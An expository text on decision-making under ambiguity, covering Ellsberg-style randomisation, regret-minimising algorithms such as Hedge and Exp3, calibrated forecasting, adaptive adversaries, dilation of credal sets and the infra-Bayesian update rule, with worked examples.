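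Saito's own theory gives the two calculations weights. A number δ between 0 and 1 represents how far the agent believes that its own randomising removes the uncertainty. For the gambler's penny,

value = δ × 0.5 + (1 − δ) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.2δ,

so the gambler prefers the penny to the 40 cents from h if δ is above 1/2. An agent may toss the coin only in its head, where nobody can watch, so Saito infers δ from choices between menus of options. A menu containing only f is worth 30 cents to the gambler. A menu containing f and g is worth 0.3 + 0.2δ dollars, so the gambler would pay up to 20δ cents to have g available as well.

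Economists had already found that the answer depends on how they formalise the problem. In *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, Eichberger and Kelsey (1996) studied agents whose degrees of belief need not add up as probabilities do. These agents may strictly prefer to randomise when each act assigns a lottery to every state, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. In a framework like Savage's, where the randomising device's outcome is part of the state, they are indifferent to randomising unless they strictly prefer one device to another with the same odds.

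*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models an intermediate case, in which nature picks a set of distributions before the agent moves and a distribution from that set afterwards. Suppose the two possible sets for the coin are the chances from 0.3 to 0.5 and those from 0.5 to 0.7. If nature has picked the lower set, f could be worth as little as 30 cents and g as little as 50. If it has picked the upper set, these values are reversed. The penny is worth 40 cents with either set, because nature can respond to it only within the set already picked.

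Commitment is a problem even when nothing reacts to the toss. Once the toss has selected f, the gambler holds a ticket with a lower expectation of 30 cents and would rather have h. If it is allowed to toss again, it prefers doing so to taking h, and it will want to toss again after every result. Kuzmics and colleagues describe the same loop for Ellsberg's bets. *Randomization and dynamic consistency* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2016) examined dynamically consistent agents, which avoid such reversals because they still want to follow their original plan after learning something. These agents are indifferent to tossing a coin before the uncertainty resolves, though they may strictly prefer some tosses that come after it. A maximin agent that wants the benefit of an early toss therefore needs some way to bind itself to the result.

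Kuzmics and colleagues ran an experiment to see what people do when someone else provides the commitment. Each of the 364 subjects made a single choice. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green or yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Every subject could bet on white, green or yellow. Some could also choose a coin option, in which a third party tossed a fair coin after the draw and bet on green or yellow depending on the result. This option is better than white because it wins 50% of the time whatever is in the second urn, while white wins 49% of the time.

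Before choosing, some subjects watched short videos that matched Saito's two ways of looking at the toss. One explained that whichever colour the ball is, choosing by coin toss wins half the time, and the other that whichever side the coin lands on, the chance of winning is unknown.

| Videos shown | Bet on white, no coin option | Bet on white, coin option available | Took the coin option |
|---|---|---|---|
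| none | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| ball by ball | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| side by side | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The videos contained no new facts about the payoffs, so Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many subjects had not fully understood the standard description. After both videos, subjects without the coin option were much more likely to bet on white than subjects with it (p < 0.001), although the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. They take this as a sign that people, on reflection, approve of avoiding the unknown urn when they cannot hedge. The support for that reading is modest, because the rise from 45% to 58% could easily be chance (p = 0.142) and 17% of the subjects without the coin option said that the videos had made their preferences less clear.

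None of these theories easily explains why 23% still bet on white when they could have had the coin. The toss came after the draw, so the ball could not depend on it. The third party placed the bet, so nobody had to stick to a result. Evidence from games also suggests that randomising is not a perfect hedge. Calford (2020), in *Mixed strategies and preference for randomization in games with ambiguity averse agents*, applied Saito's theory to earlier experiments and found that the data did not fit the strongest preference for randomising.

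### Omega's two questions

The urn in Ellsberg's problem doesn't react to what the person does, but the opponent does in "Dutch-booking Bayesians", a thought experiment from the literature on infra-Bayesianism. The opponent is a powerful predictor called Omega. In each round, Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, A or B. Each has a 50% chance of the answer yes, and the answers are independent. The player can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows the answers and can foresee how the player would bet on each question.

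Bob is a Bayesian who thinks his bet has no influence on the question or its answer. He expects to be right half the time, so he values a bet at 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1, or 5 cents, and takes it. Suppose he would say yes to both questions. If at least one of those answers would be wrong, Omega asks him a question he will get wrong.

| True answers to A and B | Question Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|
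| yes, yes | either | +$1.10 |
| yes, no | B | −$1.00 |
| no, yes | A | −$1.00 |
| no, no | either | −$1.00 |

The four rows are equally likely, so Bob's average is (1.10 − 3)/4 = −0.475, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Any other pair of bets does just as badly, because he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time. (A Dutch book in the strict sense is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Bob wins one round in four, so his loss is certain only in the long run.)

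Changing his probabilities would not protect Bob as long as he thinks his bet makes no difference to the question. Whichever question he hears, he must give one of the two answers a probability of at least 1/2, and a bet on that answer looks worth at least 5 cents. To decline, he has to believe that the question depends on how he would bet. In the thought experiment, this belief counts as an odd view of cause and effect, but it describes Omega accurately, and a Bayesian who had it among his hypotheses could learn to decline.

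Ingrid, the set-based agent, has a credal set containing every joint distribution in which the answers have the stated odds, with no restriction on which question Omega asks. For each pair of bets, some member of the set gives her an average of −$0.475. If she bets on only one of the questions, her average can fall to −$0.50, because Omega can ask that question exactly when she would get it wrong. Declining is worth zero under every member, so a maximin agent without a random device declines.

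The published example does not give Ingrid a coin, so the arithmetic below is an extension of it. Suppose she waits for the question, tosses a fair coin that Omega cannot foresee, and bets on yes if it lands heads and on no if it lands tails. She is right half the time however Omega chose the question, so she gains 5 cents a round on average. No strategy guarantees more, since Omega might be choosing its questions at random, in which case every bet gains 5 cents on average. Ingrid's refusal is therefore the best choice only for an agent that can't randomise.

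Randomising protects an agent only against an opponent that cannot foresee the result. If Omega can foresee the coin toss as well, it knows what Ingrid will say to each question and asks one she will get wrong. Betting by the coin then loses $0.475 on average, the same as Bob's result, so she declines again and gets nothing.

Even a little foresight removes the gain. If Omega foresees the toss in one round out of ten, Ingrid's average from betting is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.475, a loss of a quarter of a cent. She loses the same amount if Omega never foresees the toss but knows that her coin lands heads 55% of the time, because Omega can then favour questions whose true answer is no.

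Choosing at random may not protect a computer program that plays against a machine with a copy of its code. Many programs produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the seed. If the seed is in the code, the machine can run the copy and learn every random choice in advance. To be protected, the program needs randomness from outside the code, such as electrical noise that the machine cannot measure before it moves.

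## What can an agent guarantee with no hypothesis about its environment?

A deterministic program that predicts coin flips can be wrong every time if the machine producing the flips has a copy of it, while a gambler who guesses by tossing a fair coin is right half the time. But the gambler does no better when the machine shows heads on every flip, a pattern a learning agent ought to exploit. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out, an agent that assumes nothing about its data can't guarantee a low total loss. It can, however, guarantee that it will do almost as well as the best strategy on some list. Suppose the agent incurs a *loss* between 0 and 1 each round, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its *hindsight regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the single strategy on the list that did best.

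Deterministic agents fail by this measure too. If the list contains "always heads" and "always tails", one of them is right in each round, so the better one makes at most T/2 mistakes over T rounds. An agent that is wrong every time therefore has a hindsight regret of at least T/2. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) extends this argument to any number of options. Guessing with a fair coin also gives an average regret of T/2 if the outcome is heads in every round. To do better, the agent has to randomise with odds that change as it learns.

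### Following the best of many experts

In 1997 Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published *Hedge*, an algorithm that adjusts its odds in this way. It uses N *experts*, which can be any rules that recommend an action each round. None of them needs to describe the environment correctly. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and each round has three steps:

1. The agent draws an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its recommendation.
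2. The agent observes the loss of every expert, including those it didn't follow.
3. The agent multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate.

For the machine whose runs of heads and tails double in length, the experts are "heads", "tails" and "repeat", which predicts heads first and then always predicts the previous result. If η is ln 2, each mistake halves an expert's weight.

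| Flip | Weights of heads, tails, repeat | Result | Experts that are wrong | Agent's chance of a mistake | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | heads | tails | 1/3 | 1, 1/2, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1/2, 1 | tails | heads, repeat | 2/2.5 = 0.80 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | tails | heads | 1/3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 |

The agent expects about 1.47 mistakes in these three flips. The best experts make one each, so its hindsight regret is 0.47.

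If η is √(8 ln N/T), Hedge's expected regret against the best expert is at most √(T ln N/2). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this result to Freund and Schapire. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or roughly one extra mistake per hundred rounds. With a million experts, it rises only to 263. Over the first 127 flips of the doubling runs, "repeat" makes six mistakes, so Hedge makes at most 14.4 on average. The gambler who used Laplace's rule lost 42 bets on the same flips.

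The proof tracks the experts' total weight W. *Prediction in Online Convex Optimization for Parametrizable Objective Functions* (2019) uses a similar calculation.

1. W starts at N. If the best expert's total loss is L\*, its final weight is exp(−ηL\*), so W ends at or above that number.
2. In a round where the agent's expected loss is m, W shrinks by a factor equal to the average of exp(−η × loss) under the agent's odds. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, this factor is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8).
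3. If L is the agent's total expected loss, then exp(−ηL\*) ≤ N exp(−ηL + η²T/8). Taking logarithms gives L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
4. The chosen η makes the two terms on the right equal. Each is √(T ln N/8), so they sum to √(T ln N/2).

The proof doesn't depend on where the losses come from. An opponent may even choose them after seeing the agent's odds, provided it can't see which expert the agent draws. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) describes Hedge as minimax optimal for this problem. An agent that doesn't know T in advance can use a learning rate that decreases over the rounds.

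If η is 1 and an expert's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observation, step 3 of Hedge multiplies the expert's weight by that probability, as Bayes' rule does. But Hedge's guarantee doesn't require any expert to be right. The guarantee's value depends on how good the best expert is, so if every expert is wrong half the time, Hedge may be too.

### Seeing only one reward

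Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a gambler in a rigged casino, where the owner sets the payout of every slot machine in each round. The gambler sees only the payout of the machine they play, so they can't carry out Hedge's second step. Researchers call this a *bandit problem*, after "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine.

The *Exp3* algorithm runs Hedge on estimated losses instead. Suppose it plays machine i with probability pᵢ and suffers a loss ℓᵢ. It records an estimated loss of ℓᵢ/pᵢ for that machine and zero for all the others. The estimate is correct on average, because

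pᵢ × (ℓᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = ℓᵢ.

For example, if the gambler plays a machine with probability 0.2 and loses 0.6, the estimate is 0.6/0.2 = 3. In four rounds out of five, on average, the gambler plays another machine and the estimate is zero, so the estimate averages 0.6. Without the division, a machine would seem to lose little because the gambler seldom played it.

The method needs every probability to be above zero, because a gambler who stopped playing a machine would never find out if the owner had made it the best one. Exponential weights never reach zero, so the basic version explores without a separate rule for it, as *Online Learning* (2019) observes.

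With K machines, the expected loss of Exp3 exceeds that of the best single machine by at most √(2TK ln K). For 10 machines and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 679, compared with 107 for Hedge. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor.

This bound holds on average, and a single run can do much worse. The estimates for rarely played machines vary widely, and *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) notes that Exp3's regret can grow in proportion to T with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows. A variant called Exp3.P keeps a minimum chance of playing each machine and adds a bonus to each machine's estimated gain, with larger bonuses for machines it seldom plays. With 10 machines, it has a 99% chance of keeping its hindsight regret below 43% of T when T is 10,000, and below 4.3%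 of T when T is a million.

### Calibrated forecasts

Randomising can also protect a forecaster. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for every other forecast it uses. In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Suppose an opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

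Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration if it randomises. They had circulated the result since 1991, but Hart (2022) says in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected it without review because it "cannot be true". Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who sees all past forecasts but not today's random draw. The forecaster can choose from N evenly spaced forecasts, such as 5%, 15%, up to 95% when N is 10.

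1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself be random. It could work out each day's chance of rain and announce the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding causes an error of at most 1/(2N).
2. The actual number of rainy days also varies by chance. If a forecast is used on n days, the typical deviation is at most √n/2. Averaged over all the forecasts and T days, this adds at most ½√(N/T), which equals 1/(2N) when T is N³.
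3. The forecaster therefore has a reply to every strategy that keeps the average error to 1/N. The game is finite, so by the minimax theorem a single randomised strategy guarantees the same error against every rainmaker.

Reducing the error to 10 percentage points thus takes a thousand days, and reducing it to one point takes a million. The proof shows that the strategy exists but doesn't construct it, although other researchers have since found explicit procedures. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) proves the result for any finite number of outcomes.

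Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, although the pattern is easy to predict. *Calibeating* (2022) sets a stricter goal. The forecaster sees a rival's forecasts and must beat the rival's average squared error by the rival's calibration error. If the rival says 80% before every rainy day and 20% before every dry one, the rival's average squared error and calibration error are both 0.04, so the forecaster's average squared error must approach zero.

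Even imperfect calibration can be enough for good decisions. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers a maximin agent, which maximises its worst-case expected payoff over all the true probabilities consistent with certain calibration tests. Suppose the agent carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 30%. On those days the forecasts average 60%, and it rains 60% of the time. Individual forecasts may still be wrong, but the agent gets the average payoff it expected, because the value of carrying an umbrella is linear in the chance of rain. If the forecasts pass such a test for every action, acting as if they were correct is a maximin choice. No policy can guarantee more, since the forecasts might be perfect.

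### When the opponent reacts

Hindsight regret compares the agent's score with the score a fixed action would have got against the moves the opponent actually made. But an opponent that reacts to the agent would have made different moves if the agent had acted differently. An example is the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

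| Agent's policy for 100 rounds | Points | Best fixed action against the opponent's actual moves | Hindsight regret | Points lost by not always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always defect | 104 | defect, for 104 | 0 | 196 |
| always cooperate | 300 | defect, for 500 | 200 | 0 |

The agent that ruined its own prospects gets a perfect score on the hindsight benchmark. The 500 points are also unattainable, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating with a defector.

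Cooperating earns at least one point less than defecting against any given move by the opponent, so an agent with low hindsight regret can rarely cooperate. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound for the two fixed actions is about 294 points. It therefore cooperates in at most 294 rounds on average and earns fewer than 11,000 points, whereas an agent that always cooperated would earn 30,000.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose *policy regret* as a replacement. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the agent has taken actions x₁ to xₜ. Policy regret is

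expected total of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of the total of fₜ(y, …, y).

The second term is the loss the agent would have suffered if it had taken action y from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. The last column of the table shows this measure against tit-for-tat. Against an oblivious adversary, which ignores the agent's past actions, policy regret and hindsight regret are equal.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this using an action y that the agent chooses in the first round with some positive probability p. The adversary assigns zero loss in that round. If the agent chose y, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the agent does. Otherwise, it assigns zero loss throughout. The agent's expected loss is p(T − 1), while any other fixed action would have had zero loss. With two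 actions, at least one has a p of at least 1/2, so the adversary can make the expected loss at least (T − 1)/2. The agent's hindsight regret is still zero, because all actions have the same loss within each round.

A first mistake against this adversary can never be undone, much like the traps that can stop a Bayesian agent from exploring. Less extreme opponents can also defeat a particular algorithm. For example, an adversary can copy Exp3's calculations and assign each option a loss equal to the probability Exp3 currently gives it. These probabilities then become nearly equal, so with two options Exp3 loses about half a unit per round, while the average loss of an agent that stuck to either option would shrink towards zero.

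Arora and colleagues prove a guarantee against adversaries that remember only a fixed number of rounds. The agent repeats each action for a block of rounds and gives its learning algorithm only the block's average loss. In a block of 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, cooperating earns an average of at least 2.97 points and defecting at most 1.04, whatever happened in the previous block, so the agent learns to cooperate. With Exp3 as the learning algorithm, policy regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is faster than √T, but regret per round still approaches zero.

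Hindsight regret remains useful in game theory because, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out, an equilibrium is also defined by what a player could gain if the others did not react. But low hindsight regret doesn't imply low policy regret, or vice versa. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines how the two are related. For example, an agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat has no policy regret against fixed actions, but its hindsight regret grows by 2 points every round.

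### What an adversary makes harder

Foster and colleagues ask how much harder a problem becomes when an adversary can change the environment between rounds. The agent knows a class of models, each giving the distribution of rewards and observations for every decision. In each round the agent picks a decision and the adversary picks a model. The benchmark is the best fixed decision in hindsight.

Their answer uses the *decision-estimation coefficient*. Let R be the agent's current guess at the model, and let p be the odds with which it picks a decision d. For a positive number γ, the coefficient is

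min over p of max over M of the average of { shortfall of d under M − γ D(M, R; d) }.

The shortfall is how much less reward d brings under M than the best decision would. D is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the predictions of M and R differ about the result of d. The coefficient is low if the agent can choose odds with which it either earns nearly as much as the best decision would or is likely to learn that its guess is wrong.

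If the environment is fixed, the coefficient of the original class determines how fast the agent can learn, under some technical conditions. If an adversary picks the models, what matters is the coefficient of the class's *convex hull*, which contains the original models and every mixture of them. An adversary can draw a model from the same mixture every round, so the agent must cope with mixtures. More surprisingly, Foster and colleagues prove that coping with fixed mixtures is also enough for sublinear regret against an adversary that adapts.

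An adversary therefore adds little difficulty if the class contains all mixtures of its members. For example, mixing sets of reward distributions for K slot machines produces another set of reward distributions for the same machines. The coefficient here is at most K/γ, which gives regret of order √(TK ln K), like that of Exp3. Problems whose average reward is a linear or convex function of the decision also stay learnable.

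A mixture of two Markov decision processes is usually not itself a Markov decision process, because earlier states reveal which of the two is running, so the next state no longer depends only on the current state and action. With a fixed process, regret grows as √T times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. If an adversary can replace the process before each episode, the difficulty grows as A^min(S − 1, H) for A actions, S states and H steps. With 2 actions, 21 states and 20 steps, this is about a million. The problem is easier if the adversary can change only the rewards and the agent knows the rest of the process.

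These results concern how much data an agent needs, not how much computation. Foster and colleagues' algorithm takes time and memory proportional to the number of possible decisions, so it is impractical when there are many. Their benchmark accounts for how the environment reacts within an episode but not for how the adversary would have chosen later models if the agent had behaved differently.

Kosoy and Pathak cite these difficulties as a reason to replace the hindsight benchmark with the worst-case value of a partly specified hypothesis. They also discuss *smoothed adversaries*, which must choose from distributions that aren't too concentrated. Suppose an agent must say whether each number between 0 and 1 lies above an unknown cut-off. An unrestricted adversary can keep asking about the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off might still be, and decide the answer by tossing a coin.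 The agent is then wrong half the time, although some cut-off fits all the answers. But if the adversary must draw its numbers from a density of at most 10, each number has at most a 1% chance of falling in a given interval of length 0.001. Such a restriction makes learning in sequence as easy as learning from independent data. However, the permitted distributions form a credal set that the agent must know in advance, so this guarantee relies on a hypothesis about the environment.

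## How should a set of probabilities change with evidence?

An agent with one probability distribution revises it by Bayes' rule. The usual extension to a credal set K is to apply the rule to every member separately. After observing an event E, the agent replaces each P in K with the distribution that gives any event A the probability

P(A | E) = P(A and E)/P(E).

This requires every member to give E a probability above zero. Economists call the method *full Bayesian updating*.

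How much the agent learns in this way depends on what its set contains. Laplace's rule treats a coin as if one head and one tail had come up before the first flip. Suppose the gambler's set contains one distribution that starts with eight imaginary heads and two imaginary tails, another that starts with two heads and eight tails, and all weighted averages of the two. The chance of heads on the first flip ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If 60 of the first 100 flips land heads, the two extreme forecasts for the next flip are 68/110 and 62/110, so the interval shrinks to between 0.56 and 0.62.

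Now suppose the set is built from coins with a fixed chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.7. Under each of these distributions the flips are independent, so earlier flips don't change the probability of heads on the next one. After ten heads in a row the interval is still 0.3 to 0.7, although the run is nearly 5,000 times as likely with the 0.7 coin as with the 0.3 coin. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (2019) calls it unreasonable to insist that a completely indeterminate belief must stay so after learning. There may be reason to disregard distributions that gave the observed event a very low probability.

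*Maximum likelihood updating* goes furthest in this direction. It keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability, so after the ten heads only the 0.7 coin remains. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) describes a family of rules that includes both extremes. The agent sets a threshold, discards the distributions that gave the evidence too little probability, and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. If the gambler keeps every distribution that made the ten heads at least a tenth as likely as the 0.7 coin did, the interval becomes 0.56 to 0.7. Like Halpern and Leung's weights, this method suits only a coin whose bias stays fixed.

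### When learning widens the interval

Suppose a sealed envelope holds a card marked "heads" or "tails", and the gambler knows nothing about how the card was chosen. Let p be the chance that the card is marked "heads". Someone tosses a fair coin out of the gambler's sight, independently of the card. The credal set contains one joint distribution for every p from 0 to 1.

| | Card says heads | Card says tails |
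|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |
| Coin lands tails | p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |

The chance that the coin landed heads is 1/2 under every member. A friend who has seen both the coin and the card now tells the gambler whether they match. The chance of a match is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, so

P(heads | match) = (p/2)/(1/2) = p, and P(heads | no match) = 1 − p.

Because p can be anything from 0 to 1, the interval for heads widens from exactly 1/2 to [0, 1], whichever answer the friend gives. *Dilation* is this widening of an interval under every possible outcome of an observation. It happens here because, once the gambler knows whether the coin and the card match, what the card shows determines what the coin shows, so the gambler is now as ignorant about the coin as about the card.

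Some philosophers consider this result absurd and think it discredits sets of probabilities, because news should never increase ignorance. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, reply that such examples rest on a confusion about independence. They rely on work by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, who published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. It follows from that study that an observation cannot dilate an event if the two are independent under every member of the set, because conditioning then leaves each member's probability for the event, and therefore the interval, unchanged.

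To measure dependence, Pedersen and Wheeler divide the probability that two events happen together by the product of their separate probabilities. The result is 1 if the events are independent. For heads and a match it is

(p/2)/(1/2 × 1/2) = 2p.

The coin is independent of the card, but it is independent of the match only if p is exactly 1/2. If p is larger, a match makes heads more likely, and if p is smaller, less likely. A person who calls the friend's answer irrelevant to the coin is therefore assuming an independence that is false under almost every member of the set.

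### Can free evidence do harm?

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. A maximin agent can expect to lose. Suppose the gambler must choose between a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads and a sure 40 cents. Before the friend speaks, the ticket is worth 50 cents under every probability in the set, so the gambler takes it. After either answer, the ticket's lower expectation is zero, so the gambler takes the 40 cents. A gambler who foresees this would pay up to 10 cents to stop the friend from speaking.

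Pedersen and Wheeler report that Levi and Seidenfeld first noticed the conflict when they read Good's proof, and Good published an example in 1974. Writers have since disagreed about what to give up. Some reject sets of probabilities. Henry Kyburg kept imprecision but gave up strict conditioning, and always used the most precise estimate that the evidence supported. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 that an agent should work out whether a piece of evidence is worth updating on before it updates. Pedersen and Wheeler object that this raises the problem of how to interpret probabilities of probabilities.

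Their defence explains why the interval widens, but the gambler still loses the 10 cents. Before hearing the friend's answer, the gambler could decide to take the ticket whatever the friend says, and that plan is worth 50 cents under every probability in the set. The loss occurs because the gambler abandons the plan after hearing the answer, not because of the answer itself.

### A broken plan

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) analyses the same problem with a version of Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A host draws a ball, looks at it and says whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the player bets on red or black and wins $1 for the right colour. If the ball is yellow, the player wins $1 in the generous version of the game and nothing in the strict version.

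In the generous version, planning to bet on black amounts to Ellsberg's bet on "black or yellow", whose lower expectation is 2/3 of a dollar. Planning to bet on red amounts to his bet on "red or yellow", whose lower expectation is 1/3 of a dollar. The maximin player therefore plans to bet on black.

The host now says that the ball isn't yellow, and the player applies Bayes' rule to every member of the set. If the urn has no black balls, the ball is certainly red. If it has no yellow balls, the ball is red with probability 1/3 and black with probability 2/3. The lower expectation of red is therefore 1/3 and that of black is zero, so the player switches to red. Maximin with member-by-member updating is dynamically inconsistent, because the player makes this switch whenever the ball isn't yellow and so ends up with "red or yellow", the plan that looked worse at the start.

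The player isn't making a mistake in arithmetic. The guarantee of 2/3 counts the draws on which the ball is yellow, and the player now knows that this isn't one of them. If the urn has no black balls, a player who sticks to black is sure to lose. But a player who expects to play many times should care about the average over all draws from the same urn:

| Contents of the urn | Wins in 100 generous games, betting on black | Wins in 100 generous games, betting on red |
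|---|---|---|
| 30 red, 60 yellow | 67 | 100 |
| 30 red, 60 black | 67 | 33 |

Betting on black has the better worst case as a policy. The argument for switching is stronger if the player will play only once and made no plan before hearing the news.

Changing the update rule doesn't solve the problem if the agent considers only what can still happen. In the strict version, the best plan is to bet on red, which guarantees 1/3, whereas black guarantees nothing. But once the host has ruled out yellow, both versions offer the same two bets on the same ball for the same prizes. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that an agent who considers only the rest of the game must make the same choice in both versions, so it must depart from one of the two plans. Maximum likelihood updating, for example, keeps only the urn without yellow balls, because that urn made the host's answer certain. It then favours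 black, which is the best plan in the generous version but not in the strict one.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism preserves both plans by recording what the agent would have received on the branches that the evidence ruled out. Its basic object is the *a-measure*, a pair (λμ, b) in which μ is a probability distribution and λ and b are numbers of at least zero. If f gives the payoff of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, the a-measure values it at

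λ E_μ[f] + b.

An *infradistribution* Ψ is a closed convex set of a-measures that values f by its least favourable member:

E_Ψ[f] = min over (λμ, b) in Ψ of { λ E_μ[f] + b }.

It must also be *normalised*, meaning that a payoff of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has value 1. The complete definition adds every point that would never lower the value of any payoff, so two sets that agree on the value of every payoff count as the same infradistribution. An ordinary credal set is the special case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

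Suppose the agent observes the event L, and let g(x) be the payoff it would have received in each outcome x outside L. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who built software that uses the update, write it in one line. In the notation used here, it is

(λμ, b) → (λμ_L, b + λ Σ μ(x) g(x)), with the sum over all x outside L.

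The measure μ_L keeps the probabilities that μ gives to outcomes in L, without rescaling them, and assigns zero to all other outcomes. The expected payoff from those other outcomes is added to the constant.

In the urn example, each member of the set gives red probability 1/3, black k and yellow 2/3 − k, for some k between 0 and 2/3. After the host says "not yellow", red keeps its weight of 1/3 and black keeps its weight of k. The constant is 2/3 − k in the generous version and zero in the strict version. Since the update is linear, we only need to check the two corners of the set, k = 0 and k = 2/3.

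| Corner of the set | Generous: black | Generous: red | Strict: black | Strict: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no black balls, k = 0 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| no yellow balls, k = 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| lowest value | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The player bets on black in the generous version and red in the strict version, as planned. The agent's choices after updating match its original plan for any set and any event. If the agent receives f inside L, the value of f under the updated a-measure is λ times the sum of μ(x) f(x) inside L, plus λ times the sum of μ(x) g(x) outside L, plus b. The plan "f inside L and g outside it" has the same value under the original a-measure. The lowest values are therefore also equal, so the agent ranks its remaining options as it ranked the corresponding plans at the start.

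The constant can determine the agent's choice even when every member gave the evidence the same probability. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In one, called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the other, called REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails, but if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

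The coin lands heads, which had a probability of 1/2 in both environments. If the agent ignores the other branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the two look equally good. Suppose instead that the agent counts the other branch, and that it would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails. That branch adds a constant 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, so the agent should say "tails". If the agent would have foolishly said "heads" after tails, the constants are 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 and 0.25, while saying "tails" is worth 0 and 0.75, so the agent should say "heads". The best answer after heads therefore depends on what the agent would have said after tails.

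### Normalisation and Bayes' rule

After the update, the set may no longer value a payoff of 0 at 0 and a payoff of 1 at 1. Let V(f) be the lowest value of f over the updated a-measures. The agent normalises the set by a shift and a rescaling, which leave the ranking of its options unchanged:

new value of f = (V(f) − V(0))/(V(1) − V(0)).

If the agent began with a single distribution μ, V(f) is the sum of μ(x) f(x) over outcomes in L, plus a constant. Subtracting V(0) removes the constant, and the divisor V(1) − V(0) is the probability of L, so the new value is the ordinary conditional expectation. Bayes' rule is therefore a special case, and an agent with one distribution can ignore what it would have received at outcomes outside L.

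For a set of probabilities, the divisor measures how much the agent can still gain or lose. It is zero if the worst case is the same whatever happens inside L. The update is then undefined, as Bayes' rule is for an event of probability zero.

Normalising the urn reveals what the updated beliefs have become. In the generous version, a bet that pays f_r on red and f_b on black has the value f_r/3 + k f_b + 2/3 − k. No payoff exceeds 1, so the minimum is always at k = 2/3, and

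V(f) = f_r/3 + 2f_b/3.

This is already normalised, and it is the expected value under a single distribution that gives red 1/3 and black 2/3. In the strict version the minimum is always at k = 0, so V(f) is f_r/3, and normalising gives f_r. The player now acts as if the ball were certainly red, and would refuse a sure 99 cents to bet on red. If the urn has 60 black balls, that bet wins only one time in three.

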